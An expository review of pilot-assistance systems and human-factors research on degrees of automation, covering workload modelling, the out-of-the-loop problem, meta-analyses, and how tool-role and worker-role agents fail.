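Yannick Brand and Schulte used the rules to build a working associate for a transport helicopter, in a simulator in Munich. As in the earlier Munich helicopter project, the commander directs three scouting drones while a second pilot flies the helicopter.

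#### Modelling the tasks

The associate and a machine that takes delegated orders both need a task model, but the associate uses its model to follow work that nobody has explained to it. The model therefore has to cover every task the crew might have to do.

Honecker's (2021) dissertation, *Aufgabenzentriertes Pilotenassistenzsystem mit maschineller Tätigkeitserkennung und Workload-Abschätzung*, covers the parts of a pilot assistance system that observe the crew. It describes a model with 252 tasks, 90 of which the system can recognise from what the pilots do. The rest are broader headings or serve other purposes, such as planning. The entry for a task can include how long it takes, what has to come before it, which signs reveal it, and how demanding it is. For example, checking the altimeter's pressure setting takes one to three seconds and comes after checking the transponder. The system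 can recognise it when a pilot glances at or touches the right line of the checklist. Some tasks come in several versions, from fully manual to fully automatic.

#### Comparing the plan with what the crew does

A planning program works with the commander to turn the mission order into a sequence of large tasks, such as flying into the area of operations. The associate then breaks each of these into the smallest tasks in the model, producing a detailed list of what each pilot should be doing and when.

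To find out what they are actually doing, the associate collects clues. Cameras track where each pilot is looking, microphones detect whether someone is speaking, and the software registers buttons, touchscreens and flight controls. No single clue is conclusive, since a pilot may look at the altimeter for several reasons. Honecker therefore describes each clue with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the pilot is doing a certain task, doubt that they are, and ignorance. If two clues support a task with beliefs *p*₁ and *p*₂, and neither gives any reason for doubt, the combined belief is

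*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂.

Two clues with a belief of 0.5 each thus give a combined belief of 0.75. A longer version of the rule handles clues that contradict each other. Belief also fades with time, because a button press from a minute ago is weak evidence of what the pilot is doing now. The associate counts a task as part of the pilot's current activity once belief has stayed above 0.5 for a moment.

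The separate number for ignorance is useful when a sensor fails. If a pilot's arm blocks a camera, the system records a lack of information rather than evidence that the pilot has stopped reading.

A task that is due on the list but does not appear in the pilot's activity counts as neglected.

#### Estimating and forecasting demand

The associate also estimates how much each task asks of a pilot. It uses eight channels, based on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have several separate mental resources:

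| | Spatial | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Judging positions on a map | Reading text |
| Hearing | Locating a sound | Listening to speech |
| Thinking | Imagining a route | Working with words or numbers |

The other two channels are responses, by hand or by voice. Each task has a demand between 0 and 1 on every channel, where 1 means the pilot can take on nothing more on that channel. Checking the altimeter setting scores 0.4 for reading, 0.6 for verbal thinking, 0.2 each for spatial seeing and spatial thinking, and 0 for the rest. When a pilot does several tasks at once, the system combines their demands and allows for interference between them.

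The eight channels show where a pilot is overloaded, which a single workload figure would not. If the pilot's eyes are fully occupied but their ears are free, a spoken message is better than another box on the screen.

The detailed list also covers the coming minutes, so the associate can run the same estimate ahead of time. It places future tasks on a timeline according to their durations and required order, then adds up the demands wherever tasks overlap. It predicts a workload peak wherever the total passes a threshold.

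#### Three triggers and three questions

The associate may consider helping in response to a neglected task, a predicted workload peak, or a critical event such as a system failure or a new threat to a drone. Critical events are the only triggers it cannot predict.

The associate then traces the trigger back to the task behind it and makes up to three checks. For the second, it runs another simulation, adding the missing task to everything else the crew is doing and recalculating the demand.

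| Is the crew already dealing with it? | Could they fit it in with their other tasks? | Is the risk high? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | | Leave them alone |
| No | Yes | | Direct their attention to it |
| No | No | No | Make the situation simpler |
| No | No | Yes | Take the task over, if nothing less will do |

To direct attention, the associate opens a message on the cockpit display and highlights whatever the message concerns.

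The associate can simplify a task by changing the interface or by raising the level of automation. It changed the interface when a pilot switched on the landing lights by mistake in an area where enemies might have been watching. The pilot was flying close to the ground and had little capacity for another manual task, so the associate added a shortcut to its message that let the pilot turn the lights off with one press of a button on the control stick.

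In one case, the associate took over a task after a heavily loaded helicopter had left a landing zone with enemy troops approaching. The pilot was busy with the take-off and the map and had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which also activates the helicopter's electronic defences, so the associate completed it automatically. After a takeover, a synthesised voice names the task and the display adds it to a list, much as a human colleague would mention having done it.

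### The forgotten reconnaissance task

In another simulated mission, the commander had to make sure a drone scouted each leg of the route before the helicopter flew it. While still busy with one drone's reconnaissance, the commander forgot to assign a drone to the next leg.

The associate found that the plan required a reconnaissance task nobody had assigned. It also forecast a workload peak, because the commander would have to plan the missing task and follow the current reconnaissance at the same time.

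The following numbers are invented to illustrate the forecast, but the method is Honecker's. Suppose the two tasks use only three of the eight channels:

| Channel | Following the reconnaissance | Planning the missing task | Simple sum | With interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, spatial | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Thinking, spatial | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.12 |
| Responding by hand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

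The simple sums all stay below 1, so the commander would seem to have a little capacity left. But each task makes the other harder. For two tasks with demands *d*₁ and *d*₂ on a channel, the workload there is

*d*₁ / (1 − *c*₁) + *d*₂ / (1 − *c*₂),

where *c*₁ is the interference that the first task suffers from the second, and *c*₂ is the reverse. Interference is a weighted sum of the other task's demands. For spatial thinking, Wickens's weights are 0.7 for spatial seeing, 0.8 for spatial thinking and 0.6 for responding by hand, and Honecker divides the total by 4.175 to keep it in a usable range. This gives

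*c*₁ = (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 4.175 ≈ 0.21.

Similarly, *c*₂ is about 0.19. The workload is then 0.4/0.79 + 0.5/0.81, or about 1.12. The overall workload is that of the busiest channel, so the forecast is an overload.

In terms of the three questions, the commander was not dealing with the problem and had no spare capacity to do so. The associate therefore told the planning program to work at a higher level of automation and propose the next task itself. If this cut the planning demands in the example to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the load on the busiest channel would fall to about 0.79, well within the commander's capacity.

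The unscouted leg lay directly ahead of the helicopter, so the risk asked about in the third question was high. The associate therefore accepted the proposal on the commander's behalf, and a drone set off. Normally the commander would have made that decision. If the leg had been half an hour away, the rules would have favoured a reminder, because the commander could have dealt with it after the first reconnaissance.

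### What the agent has to know

An intervention like this depends on information about the objective, the tasks and the person. The associate has much more reliable information about some of these than about others.

#### The objective

The objective is the most dependable of the three because the associate receives it in the mission order. But when the crew departs from the plan, the associate may not be able to tell whether they made a mistake or had a good reason that the order did not cover, since the same actions can fit both explanations.

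The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had this problem when it announced contact with an enemy that the pilots intended to fly past. It had used logic to infer their intent from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. Miller notes that this approach suits army helicopter crews, who train extensively in standard procedures and so have a known response to most situations. It would presumably work less well in jobs where people improvise more. Even in the helicopter, the designers found it worthwhile to let pilots correct the associate directly, for instance by indicating that they did not plan to attack and wanted no help doing so.

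#### The task model

Many numbers in the task model are unmeasured estimates. Two researchers estimated the demands of each task, using values from an earlier dissertation as a guide for some flying tasks, and averaged their answers when they disagreed. The developers guessed how strongly each clue supports a task, then adjusted the guesses until the results looked plausible. Honecker recommends replacing the demand estimates with values from experiments with expert pilots.

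Small errors in the demand values can change how the associate responds. In the illustrative calculation, reducing the two spatial demands of planning by 0.1 each would bring the busiest channel down to 0.98. This would remove the predicted overload, and the associate might only have reminded the commander. Honecker concedes that the workload formula is not fully satisfying as mathematics, but finds its results plausible as a rough estimate and as a trigger for help. The formula may also overstate workload when little is going on, because it counts only the busiest channel. This fault is tolerable in a system meant for emergencies, but less so in one that must also notice when a pilot has too little to do.

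#### The state of the operator

The agent has the most difficulty assessing the person. Honecker compared the system's record of pilots' tasks and mental load with experts' records, and the two differed considerably over periods of a few hundred milliseconds. Averaged over longer periods, the system's output gave a plausible picture of the larger tasks and the general level of workload. The system is therefore better at recognising a busy few minutes than at determining what a pilot is doing at a given instant.

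Drone supervision is particularly difficult to recognise. *Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots* (Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2023) used the same method in a fighter simulator with 11 participants, most of whom had little or no real flying experience. Because people who supervise several machines keep shifting their gaze, the system recorded scattered fragments of activity. It could detect that someone had started a camera feed, but not that this was one step in identifying an air-defence site.

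The researchers tried to group the fragments into larger activities with a standard statistical technique. The best version scored 9.4 out of 10 when compared by eye with the participants' own accounts. But it had trouble separating short tasks that people did at the same time. It could also group tasks only after they were finished, which is too late for an associate that has to help during the flight.

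This weakness makes it harder for the associate to judge whether the crew is already dealing with a problem. A commander who is considering which drone to send, without touching or looking at anything relevant, appears to be neglecting the task, so the associate may step in when no help is needed. Unwanted and badly explained interventions are one of the main ways associate systems fail. The associate may also stay silent when it should speak up, because eye tracking can show that a pilot looked at a warning but not that the pilot understood it. Looking at the warning is at best the first part of situation awareness.

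In the 2000s, a research field called augmented cognition measured the body and brain directly, using sensors to detect when people were overloaded, tired or bored. But these signals are also noisy, and *Cognitive Metrics Profiling* points out that they often fail to explain why performance is getting worse. An associate that knows only that the commander is under strain cannot tell which task to simplify.

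Help also changes the signal that prompted it. Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow (2005) explain in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context* that a person may look relaxed because the machine is doing much of the work. A system that relies on the sensors alone could infer that the person no longer needs help and hand back a task they cannot manage. A task model offers some protection, since the associate can calculate how demanding the task would be without its help before it withdraws.

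Task models and physiological sensors can complement each other. A sensor may detect fatigue from poor sleep, which a task model doesn't include, but not how that fatigue will affect the next task. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Adaptive Pilot Assistance* project therefore uses both psychological models and physiological measurements to estimate a pilot's workload and situation awareness, and adjusts the level of automation to match.

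## What happens to workload and situation awareness as the agent does more?

The Munich associate gives pilots as little help as possible, because its designers expected pilots to lose track of work they no longer do themselves. Most of the evidence for this expectation comes from experiments on the degree of automation. Researchers give people more or less automated versions of the same system, let them get used to it and then, in many experiments, make the system fail.

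### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a fault or taking over again after automation has been doing the work. The "loop" is the cycle of looking at the situation, deciding, acting and seeing the result. A person who only watches a machine do this tends to lose attention, especially if the machine is usually right. Automation may also mask useful feedback. A pilot flying by hand can feel the aircraft handle differently as ice builds up on the wings, but an autopilot may compensate for the ice until it reaches its limits, and the pilot then has to take over an aircraft that is hard to control. Manual skills also fade over months or years.

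Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment on the problem in 1995. They used an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, to automate a navigation task at five levels. At the lowest level, people decided alone. At the next three, they received advice from the system, approved its decisions, or could veto them. At the highest level, the system decided everything. Then the system failed, and people had to decide without it.

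People took longer to decide after full automation than after manual work, and their situation awareness was lower. They noticed the basic information but understood less of what it meant for the task. They did not report significantly less workload. Endsley and Kiris attributed the lower situation awareness mainly to the change from working with information to passively receiving it.

The losses were smaller at the intermediate levels of automation, which encouraged the idea that a medium level is best because it saves work and keeps the person partly involved. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) pointed out that few studies had tested this systematically and that the results were mixed.

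One of the awkward results comes from Endsley's own study with Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, in which 30 people ran a simulated control task and the automation failed several times. Having the computer carry out decisions helped most while the automation worked, but it made recovery harder after a failure. Yet situation awareness was higher when the computer made the decision. Handing a decision to a machine can free people to watch the situation, at least if they have no other task to fill the time.

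### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments like these are usually too small to settle much, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), a talk for NASA, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance should improve and workload should drop, but situation awareness should also drop, and performance should be worse once the automation fails.

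The experiments measured different things, from the time people took to find a fault to the accuracy of their decisions, and few reported how large their effects were. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings.

Tau compares the designs in pairs. It is 1 if the more automated design scores higher in every pair and −1 if it scores lower in every pair. Designs that did not differ significantly count as tied. With three designs, if only the most automated one is significantly better, it scores higher in two pairs, the third pair is tied, and tau is .82. An experiment with two designs has only one pair, so tau can only be 1, 0 or −1, and a difference of a fraction of a second can be enough for a 1 or −1. Tau therefore measures how consistently the results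 point in one direction, not how much performance changes.

Onnasch and colleagues then averaged tau over the experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero. The last column below is the p-value implied by their test statistic, the chance of an average at least this far from zero in the predicted direction if automation made no difference.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | Test statistic (*t*) | *p* |
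|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 4.03 | under .001 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −.337 | −2.18 | .03 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | −1.28 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | −1.81 | .05 |

The two performance results hold up. People did better with more automation while it worked, and worse when they had to do without it.

The test statistic for workload is 1.284, below the critical value of 1.363 in the paper's own table. That threshold already allows a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, rather than the usual one in twenty. The table nevertheless gives a p-value of .056, and the text describes a weak trend in the expected direction. The 12 correlations do produce a test statistic of 1.284, but for 12 experiments this corresponds to a p-value of about .11. The published p-value is half that, so it is probably a mistake.

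Workload results also varied across the individual experiments. Workload fell with more automation in six of them, rose in two and did not change significantly in four. Performance on a second task, which should improve if people have attention to spare, rose in three of eight experiments and stayed the same in the other five. One likely reason workload did not always fall is that people had to set up and check the automation. The prediction that operators will have less to do when the machine does more is therefore the weakest of the four.

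The awareness result is almost exactly at the usual 5% significance threshold. It matters because Onnasch and colleagues suspect that loss of awareness is why people cope badly with failures. They note that two experiments with a strong trade-off between routine and failure performance also found marked losses of awareness. But the strongest trade-off in their table, with a tau of 1 for routine performance and −1 after the failure, comes from a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey that found no significant effect on awareness. People may have lost something that the awareness measures did not detect, or they may just have been out of practice.

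These averages all give each experiment equal weight, however many people took part. They also depend on significance tests within each experiment, so a real effect in a small experiment can be counted as zero.

### The step from analysis to choice

Some increases in automation seem to do more harm than others. A hospital system, for example, could flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the drug through an automatic pump. Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the important boundary lies between diagnosis and recommendation, where the system moves from interpreting the situation to selecting a response.

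Six of the 18 experiments compared designs on either side of this boundary. In those six, the average correlation with routine performance rose from .51 to .68, and the correlation with performance after returning to manual control went from −.34 to −.90.

Onnasch and colleagues explain this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from the computer still has to think about the patient's kidneys and other medicines before choosing a drug. If the system later breaks down, that doctor has the knowledge ready, but one who has only approved the computer's prescriptions may not.

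The figure of −.90 is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control. Their correlations were −1 and −.82, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. The 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber also found that recovery suffered at a different point, when people no longer carried out the action. Two experiments from one group cannot establish the boundary, but it is a sensible working guess about where to be careful.

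Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks, so they doubt the simple rule that medium automation is best. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a person's failure to take over from the automation would have serious consequences.

### When more automation stops paying

Whether to accept that cost depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a more automated design saves an amount *s* on every normal job but causes an extra loss *L* whenever the automation fails, and that it fails on a fraction *p* of jobs. The design breaks even when the expected saving equals the expected loss:

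(1 − *p*) × *s* = *p* × *L*, which gives *p* = *s* / (*s* + *L*).

In this example with invented numbers, an operator plans drone flights with one of two programs. Program A analyses the weather and threats and leaves the operator to choose the route, which takes 10 minutes. Program B also chooses the route, and the operator checks it in 6 minutes. When the software fails, the operator with program A understands the situation well and finishes the job in 20 minutes, while the operator with program B has to start from nothing and takes 120.

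The saving is 4 minutes and the extra loss is 100 minutes, so the break-even failure rate is 4/104, or about 3.8% (roughly one job in 26).

| Failure rate | Average time with program A | Average time with program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| 3.8% | 10.4 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| 5% | 10.5 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

If failures can destroy an aircraft, the break-even failure rate is far lower. If each failure causes an average extra loss worth 10,000 minutes of work, program B is worth using only if it fails on fewer than about one job in 2,500. A tester would need about 7,500 jobs in a row without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low, so a designer may have to choose between the programs without knowing whether B's failure rate is low enough.

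The calculation also treats the loss as fixed, but it probably depends on the failure rate. People often miss the first failure of a system they have come to rely on and do better with later ones. Suppose engineers reduce the failure rate of both programs from 3% to 1%, but operators with program B now see failures so rarely that they need 600 minutes to recover. Their average time per job rises from 9.4 minutes to 11.9, while program A's stays close to 10, so program B is no longer the better choice. A designer who makes the software more reliable therefore also has to keep operators in practice, or the average job may take longer than before.

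### A dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear power plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that most of the correlations in those four are zero.

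In this method, though, a zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three for each design, so both could easily have missed a real effect. A third tested 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than with none, although the difference could well be chance (*p* = .14). In the fourth, from 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had airline pilots deal with icing in a flight simulator, using a display that either described the ice or told them what to do about it. When the display was wrong, pilots did worse with the version that gave instructions. This result supports the lumberjack effect. It also gives the boundary between analysing and choosing some support from a different group of researchers.

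Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) provide stronger evidence for their view in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which reports a study in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Eight licensed crews each used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a list of steps, at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual.

The crews began with a half-hour test of the reactor's pressure relief system. They opened and closed 16 small valves, one of which failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The procedure software could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. Later, a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown activated the relief system again. Each time, the crew had to close a backup valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

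More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the stuck valve, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would decline.

#### The objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve failed in this study, while the software that helped the crew stayed available and gave no wrong advice. The lumberjack effect instead concerns people who lose the automation they depend on. More help from working software might well make people better at dealing with a broken valve.

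They also reject the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been and were scored on how closely they agreed with experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. A test during the simulation, such as SAGAT, would have covered the second kind of knowledge.

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight, and that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance.

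The last objection received the clearest answer. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70). They do not regard the operators' impressions as a test of the model, because the model predicts performance and awareness, and people may dislike a new system for other reasons.

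The objection about the valve is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as a failure of automation. To the crew, the software had stopped working when they needed it, whatever the reason. Even Endsley, who otherwise largely sides with Wickens, accepts that many real failures look like this. But a program that gets stuck at a step is easier to notice than one that carries on and gives wrong instructions. The experiment therefore offers some reassurance about software that stops, but almost none about software that continues with wrong instructions.

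#### Where the dispute stands

The two sides argued again in 2024 without reaching agreement. Endsley cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which included problems with awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that the problem also affects experienced pilots in real cockpits, but they cannot show that it grows with the degree of automation, because the review does not include flights on which pilots took over without trouble.

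Endsley also suggested that awareness might have risen in the nuclear simulator because automation gave the crews time to study the plant. That benefit disappears when other work competes for people's attention, but she believed the crews had no such work. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews did have competing work, since operators in a realistic scenario have to follow several developing problems at once.

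Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex work, while Jamieson and Skraaning see no reliable pattern there and warn designers against assuming one. The evidence so far supports the effect fairly well for novices who suddenly lose an aid in a laboratory task. In a cockpit or control room, the most important case is an expert whose automation gives wrong advice. The icing experiment suggests that the effect holds in that case too, but it tested only one kind of aid.

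Researchers on both sides agree that most experiments use unrealistic failures. The automation typically breaks down at random, for no reason participants could discover. Experienced operators learn when a system is unreliable, such as in fog, and watch it more closely then. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how often experts are unprepared for a failure.

### Losing a simple aid in air traffic control

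Most experiments also include several failures in one session, so participants learn to expect them. In 2025, researchers at the University of Western Australia avoided this by giving each of 192 participants a single failure in a simulated air traffic control task.

The study used two kinds of automation. A highlighter marked aircraft that were on course to collide or pass too close, and the participant then had to separate them. A resolver separated the aircraft automatically, so it had a higher degree of automation. Some participants had only one of these and others had both. The table compares how often each group missed the failure with how often the resolver-only group missed it.

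| Automation available | What failed | Rate of missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | Baseline |
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighter | Highlighter | 42 percentage points higher |

A working highlighter helped people catch a resolver failure, and they caught it 23.6 seconds sooner, which is a long time when two aircraft are converging. But people who relied on the highlighter alone did far worse when it failed than people whose resolver failed.

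The degree of automation doesn't fully explain these results, because the people with only a highlighter did not cope best. They still had to choose and carry out every action, which should have kept them in the loop, but they seem to have relied on the highlights to decide where to look. Choosing how to separate two aircraft keeps a person informed about those two, but not about a third and fourth that the computer has failed to mark.

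The 42-point difference shows that whether a machine only analyses or also chooses is a poor guide to safety when its analysis can leave something out. It does not show that simpler automation is generally more dangerous, because the two failures are not equally easy to notice. An aid that directs attention needs to be very reliable, or the person using it needs some regular reason to look beyond it.

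### Watching a car drive

Driving is now probably the most common way people supervise automation. A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Unlike the 2014 meta-analysis, it measures the size of each effect. By the usual convention, a standardised difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

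Workload differed by 0.039 between automated and manual driving (95% confidence interval −0.076 to 0.154). The interval excludes even a small effect, so automation does not seem to make driving noticeably easier on average.

That average combines several measures of workload, which gave different results. Drivers tended to rate their workload lower with automation, but the difference was not significant. Bodily signs such as heart rate showed no difference. With automation, drivers reacted slightly more slowly to a light, sound or vibration, which normally indicates more workload, but Vasta and Biondi warn that drivers may also react slowly because they are bored and have too little to do. In studies where drivers had a second task both with and without automation, they rated automated driving as clearly easier, with a difference of 0.578. Automation seems to reduce workload when people have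 another task that can use the attention they save.

Drivers did look away from the road more. The effect was medium-sized (0.513) and remained when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel. They found signs of publication bias, where studies without a significant effect stay unpublished, in the results on workload and side tasks, but not in this result.

The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall effect was 0.281, but it came mainly from three simulator samples, where it was large (0.756). On real roads it was 0.109 and not significant. People may be more willing to pick up a phone when they cannot crash. But almost all the road studies had an experimenter in the car, which probably made drivers behave better than usual.

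Workload may also depend on drivers' experience with the system and their control over when it is on. In one of the road studies, only drivers already used to the system found automated driving less demanding. In another, the difference in workload disappeared when drivers could choose when to switch the automation on.

Drivers can look away without losing situation awareness, and Vasta and Biondi did not measure how well drivers took over after a failure. But a driver looking at the touchscreen cannot see the car ahead brake. The driving studies therefore support the early part of the out-of-the-loop explanation, in which people stop watching, more firmly than the 2014 meta-analysis does. They also show that people can stop watching without any clear reduction in workload.

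### From degrees of automation to roles

None of this research compared an agent in the tool role with one in the worker role. A role is not a degree of automation, and either role can go with a low or a high degree:

| | Tool role | Worker role |
|---|---|---|
| Low degree | A map marks threats when the pilot asks | An associate reminds the pilot of a forgotten task |
| High degree | A drone scouts a valley on a single order | An associate completes a checklist for a busy pilot |

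The research applies to the roles only because each tends to come with a typical degree of automation. Agents in the tool role are usually highly automated, since people delegate a task to be free of it. The scouting drone chooses and flies its own route, so its operator should do well while the drone works but have difficulty if they suddenly have to fly it themselves.

Supervising several drones reduces situation awareness further, because the design requires the operator to look away. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can manage, depends on how long each drone can go without attention. An operator with four drones is therefore out of the loop on at least three of them at any moment, whereas a driver in a partly automated car is supposed to keep watching, but often does not. Better displays can shorten the time it takes to catch up, but an operator who tried to stay fully aware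 of every drone would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

The degree of automation also depends on which task is considered. The operator lets the drone choose the route but has personally decided that the valley needs scouting. If the drone breaks down, the operator may be unable to fly it home but still know at once why another must replace it. The experiments mostly asked people to take back the task the machine had been doing, so they may exaggerate the harm from delegation for an operator who can send a replacement. They are more relevant to one who has to take the controls.

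An associate usually works at a low degree of automation. It reminds and warns but leaves the pilot to choose and act, which should protect the pilot's awareness, according to the 2014 meta-analysis. The air traffic control experiment is a reason for caution, because directing a pilot's attention to a neglected task is much like highlighting two aircraft. A pilot who expects the associate to point out forgotten tasks may stop checking for them, and will then miss any that the associate fails to recognise.

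At its highest level of automation, the associate takes over tasks when the pilot is busiest and has the least time to follow what it is doing. Such a takeover may last only seconds, and research on degrees of automation offers little guidance on whether people lose track in so short a time. As a sensible precaution, the Munich associate announces each takeover.

Endsley and Kaber found that performance was worse when people and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Planning alongside the human is a large part of an agent's job in the worker role, so this result is a bigger concern for that role than the low degree of automation tested would suggest. However, it comes from one experiment with 30 people and a computer much simpler than an AI agent.

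A direct comparison would keep the degree of automation the same and change only the agent's role. The comparison of on-request and automatic versions of the 1990s flight planner came close, but it measured which routes pilots chose, not how well they could carry on after losing the planner. It therefore doesn't show whether operators who must start every task themselves stay better informed than those whose agent starts some tasks.

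## How does each design fail?

An agent used as a tool relies on its orders, so it can carry out a task perfectly and still leave the operator worse off. An agent used as a worker acts on its own judgment of the situation and the crew, which can be wrong. People also work differently once they have either kind of agent, which makes some of these failures harder to catch.

### Failures of the tool role

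The simplest failure occurs when a person's order leaves out something they care about. When pilots in the 1990s flight-planning experiment asked the computer for a route past the Portland storm, their request did not include the chance that the storm would move, so the program did not account for it. A human dispatcher would probably have added a margin without being asked, because dispatchers know why the limits exist.

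An order can also fail to serve the commander's goal. Suppose a commander misreads the map and sends a drone to scout the valley west of the landing zone, when the helicopter will arrive from the east. The drone may scout the valley correctly and report that it is clear, because its task model doesn't connect the valley to the helicopter's route. The report falsely reassures the commander, which is worse than no report, since that would at least prompt a question.

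An agent in the worker role could catch that slip by comparing the order with the mission, but it would miss a similar error in the mission itself. If headquarters wrote the wrong landing zone into the mission order, the helicopter assistant will plan for that zone too. It may even warn the crew when they rightly deviate from that plan. The Munich designers accepted this risk when they ruled that an agent may not question the work objective.

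When operators delegate work, they also discover errors later, and other work can build on those errors in the meantime. If one drone misplaces a roadblock on a shared map, three others may plan their routes around the wrong spot, and the operator then has to correct the map and all three routes.

Capable automation can make people slower to notice a fault by compensating for it. On Air Transat flight 236 in 2001, an automatic fuel system moved fuel toward the leaking side of the aircraft, which helped hide the leak from the crew. The airliner ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided to a landing in the Azores.

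Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for machines that save work when people have little to do and add work when they have a lot. A flight computer does much of the work during a quiet cruise, but the pilots may have to reprogram it during the descent if air traffic control changes the runway.

Drone delegation has the same weakness. If a new threat makes four drones' orders obsolete at once, and each new order takes two minutes, the operator needs eight minutes to replace them all. The last drone follows its old order for six minutes before the operator turns to it.

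### Failures of the worker role

An agent that acts on its own initiative has to infer what the operator is trying to do, and a wrong guess affects all the help based on it. When the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate wrongly announced contact with an enemy, its changes to the map could hide the markings the crew needed to stay on their route. The pilots could correct the guess only if they noticed the error and had time.

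A wrong estimate of the operator's state leads to the wrong amount of help. If the Munich associate overestimates a pilot's workload, it may take over a task the pilot was about to do. If it underestimates the workload, it may send a reminder to a pilot who is too busy to act on it.

Even an accurate agent can interrupt needlessly much of the time, because crews usually have not forgotten anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tasks fall due during a mission and the crew overlooks five. The associate recognises 90% of real omissions and wrongly sees an omission in 5% of the other cases. Per mission, it gives

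- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 useful reminders
- 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 useless ones.

More than half of the associate's reminders are unnecessary, even though it judges about 95% of the tasks correctly. A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 2% but catch only 70% of the omissions. On each mission, the crew would then get 3.5 useful reminders and 1.9 useless ones, and the associate would miss 1.5 omissions instead of 0.5. The proportion of useless reminders rises when the crew is more careful. If the crew overlooks only one task in 100, the associate with its original threshold gives about five useless reminders for each useful one.

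How much an interruption disrupts a pilot's work depends on its timing. During cruise, a pilot can read a short message and carry on. During an approach, the same message may interrupt a radio call, and the pilot then has to remember where the call stopped. The associate could hold the message until a quieter moment, but it would have to predict how long the problem can wait and when the pilot will be free.

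An unexplained intervention gives the operator another problem to solve. A pilot who finds the landing lights off has to work out whether a colleague, a fault or the associate switched them off, and may switch them back on.

The worker role can also reverse the relationship between human and machine. The agent's proposals tend to arrive when the operator is busy. Accepting one takes a single button press, while checking it means reconstructing the reasoning behind it, so accepting is often the sensible choice. After an hour of such choices, the operator still has the authority to refuse but may in practice be doing tasks the agent assigns, under a plan the agent wrote.

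The flight-planning experiment showed a small version of this inversion, since most pilots who received a computer-made route near Portland accepted it. They did so even when they had requested the route, so the problem also occurs when the agent is a tool. It can probably become worse when the agent is a worker, because the agent then also influences which decisions come up and when.

### Complacency and automation bias

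An operator who checks the machine carefully can stop many of these failures before they do harm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on why people often don't. Complacency means monitoring automation less closely than the situation requires. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking information and using one's own judgement. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

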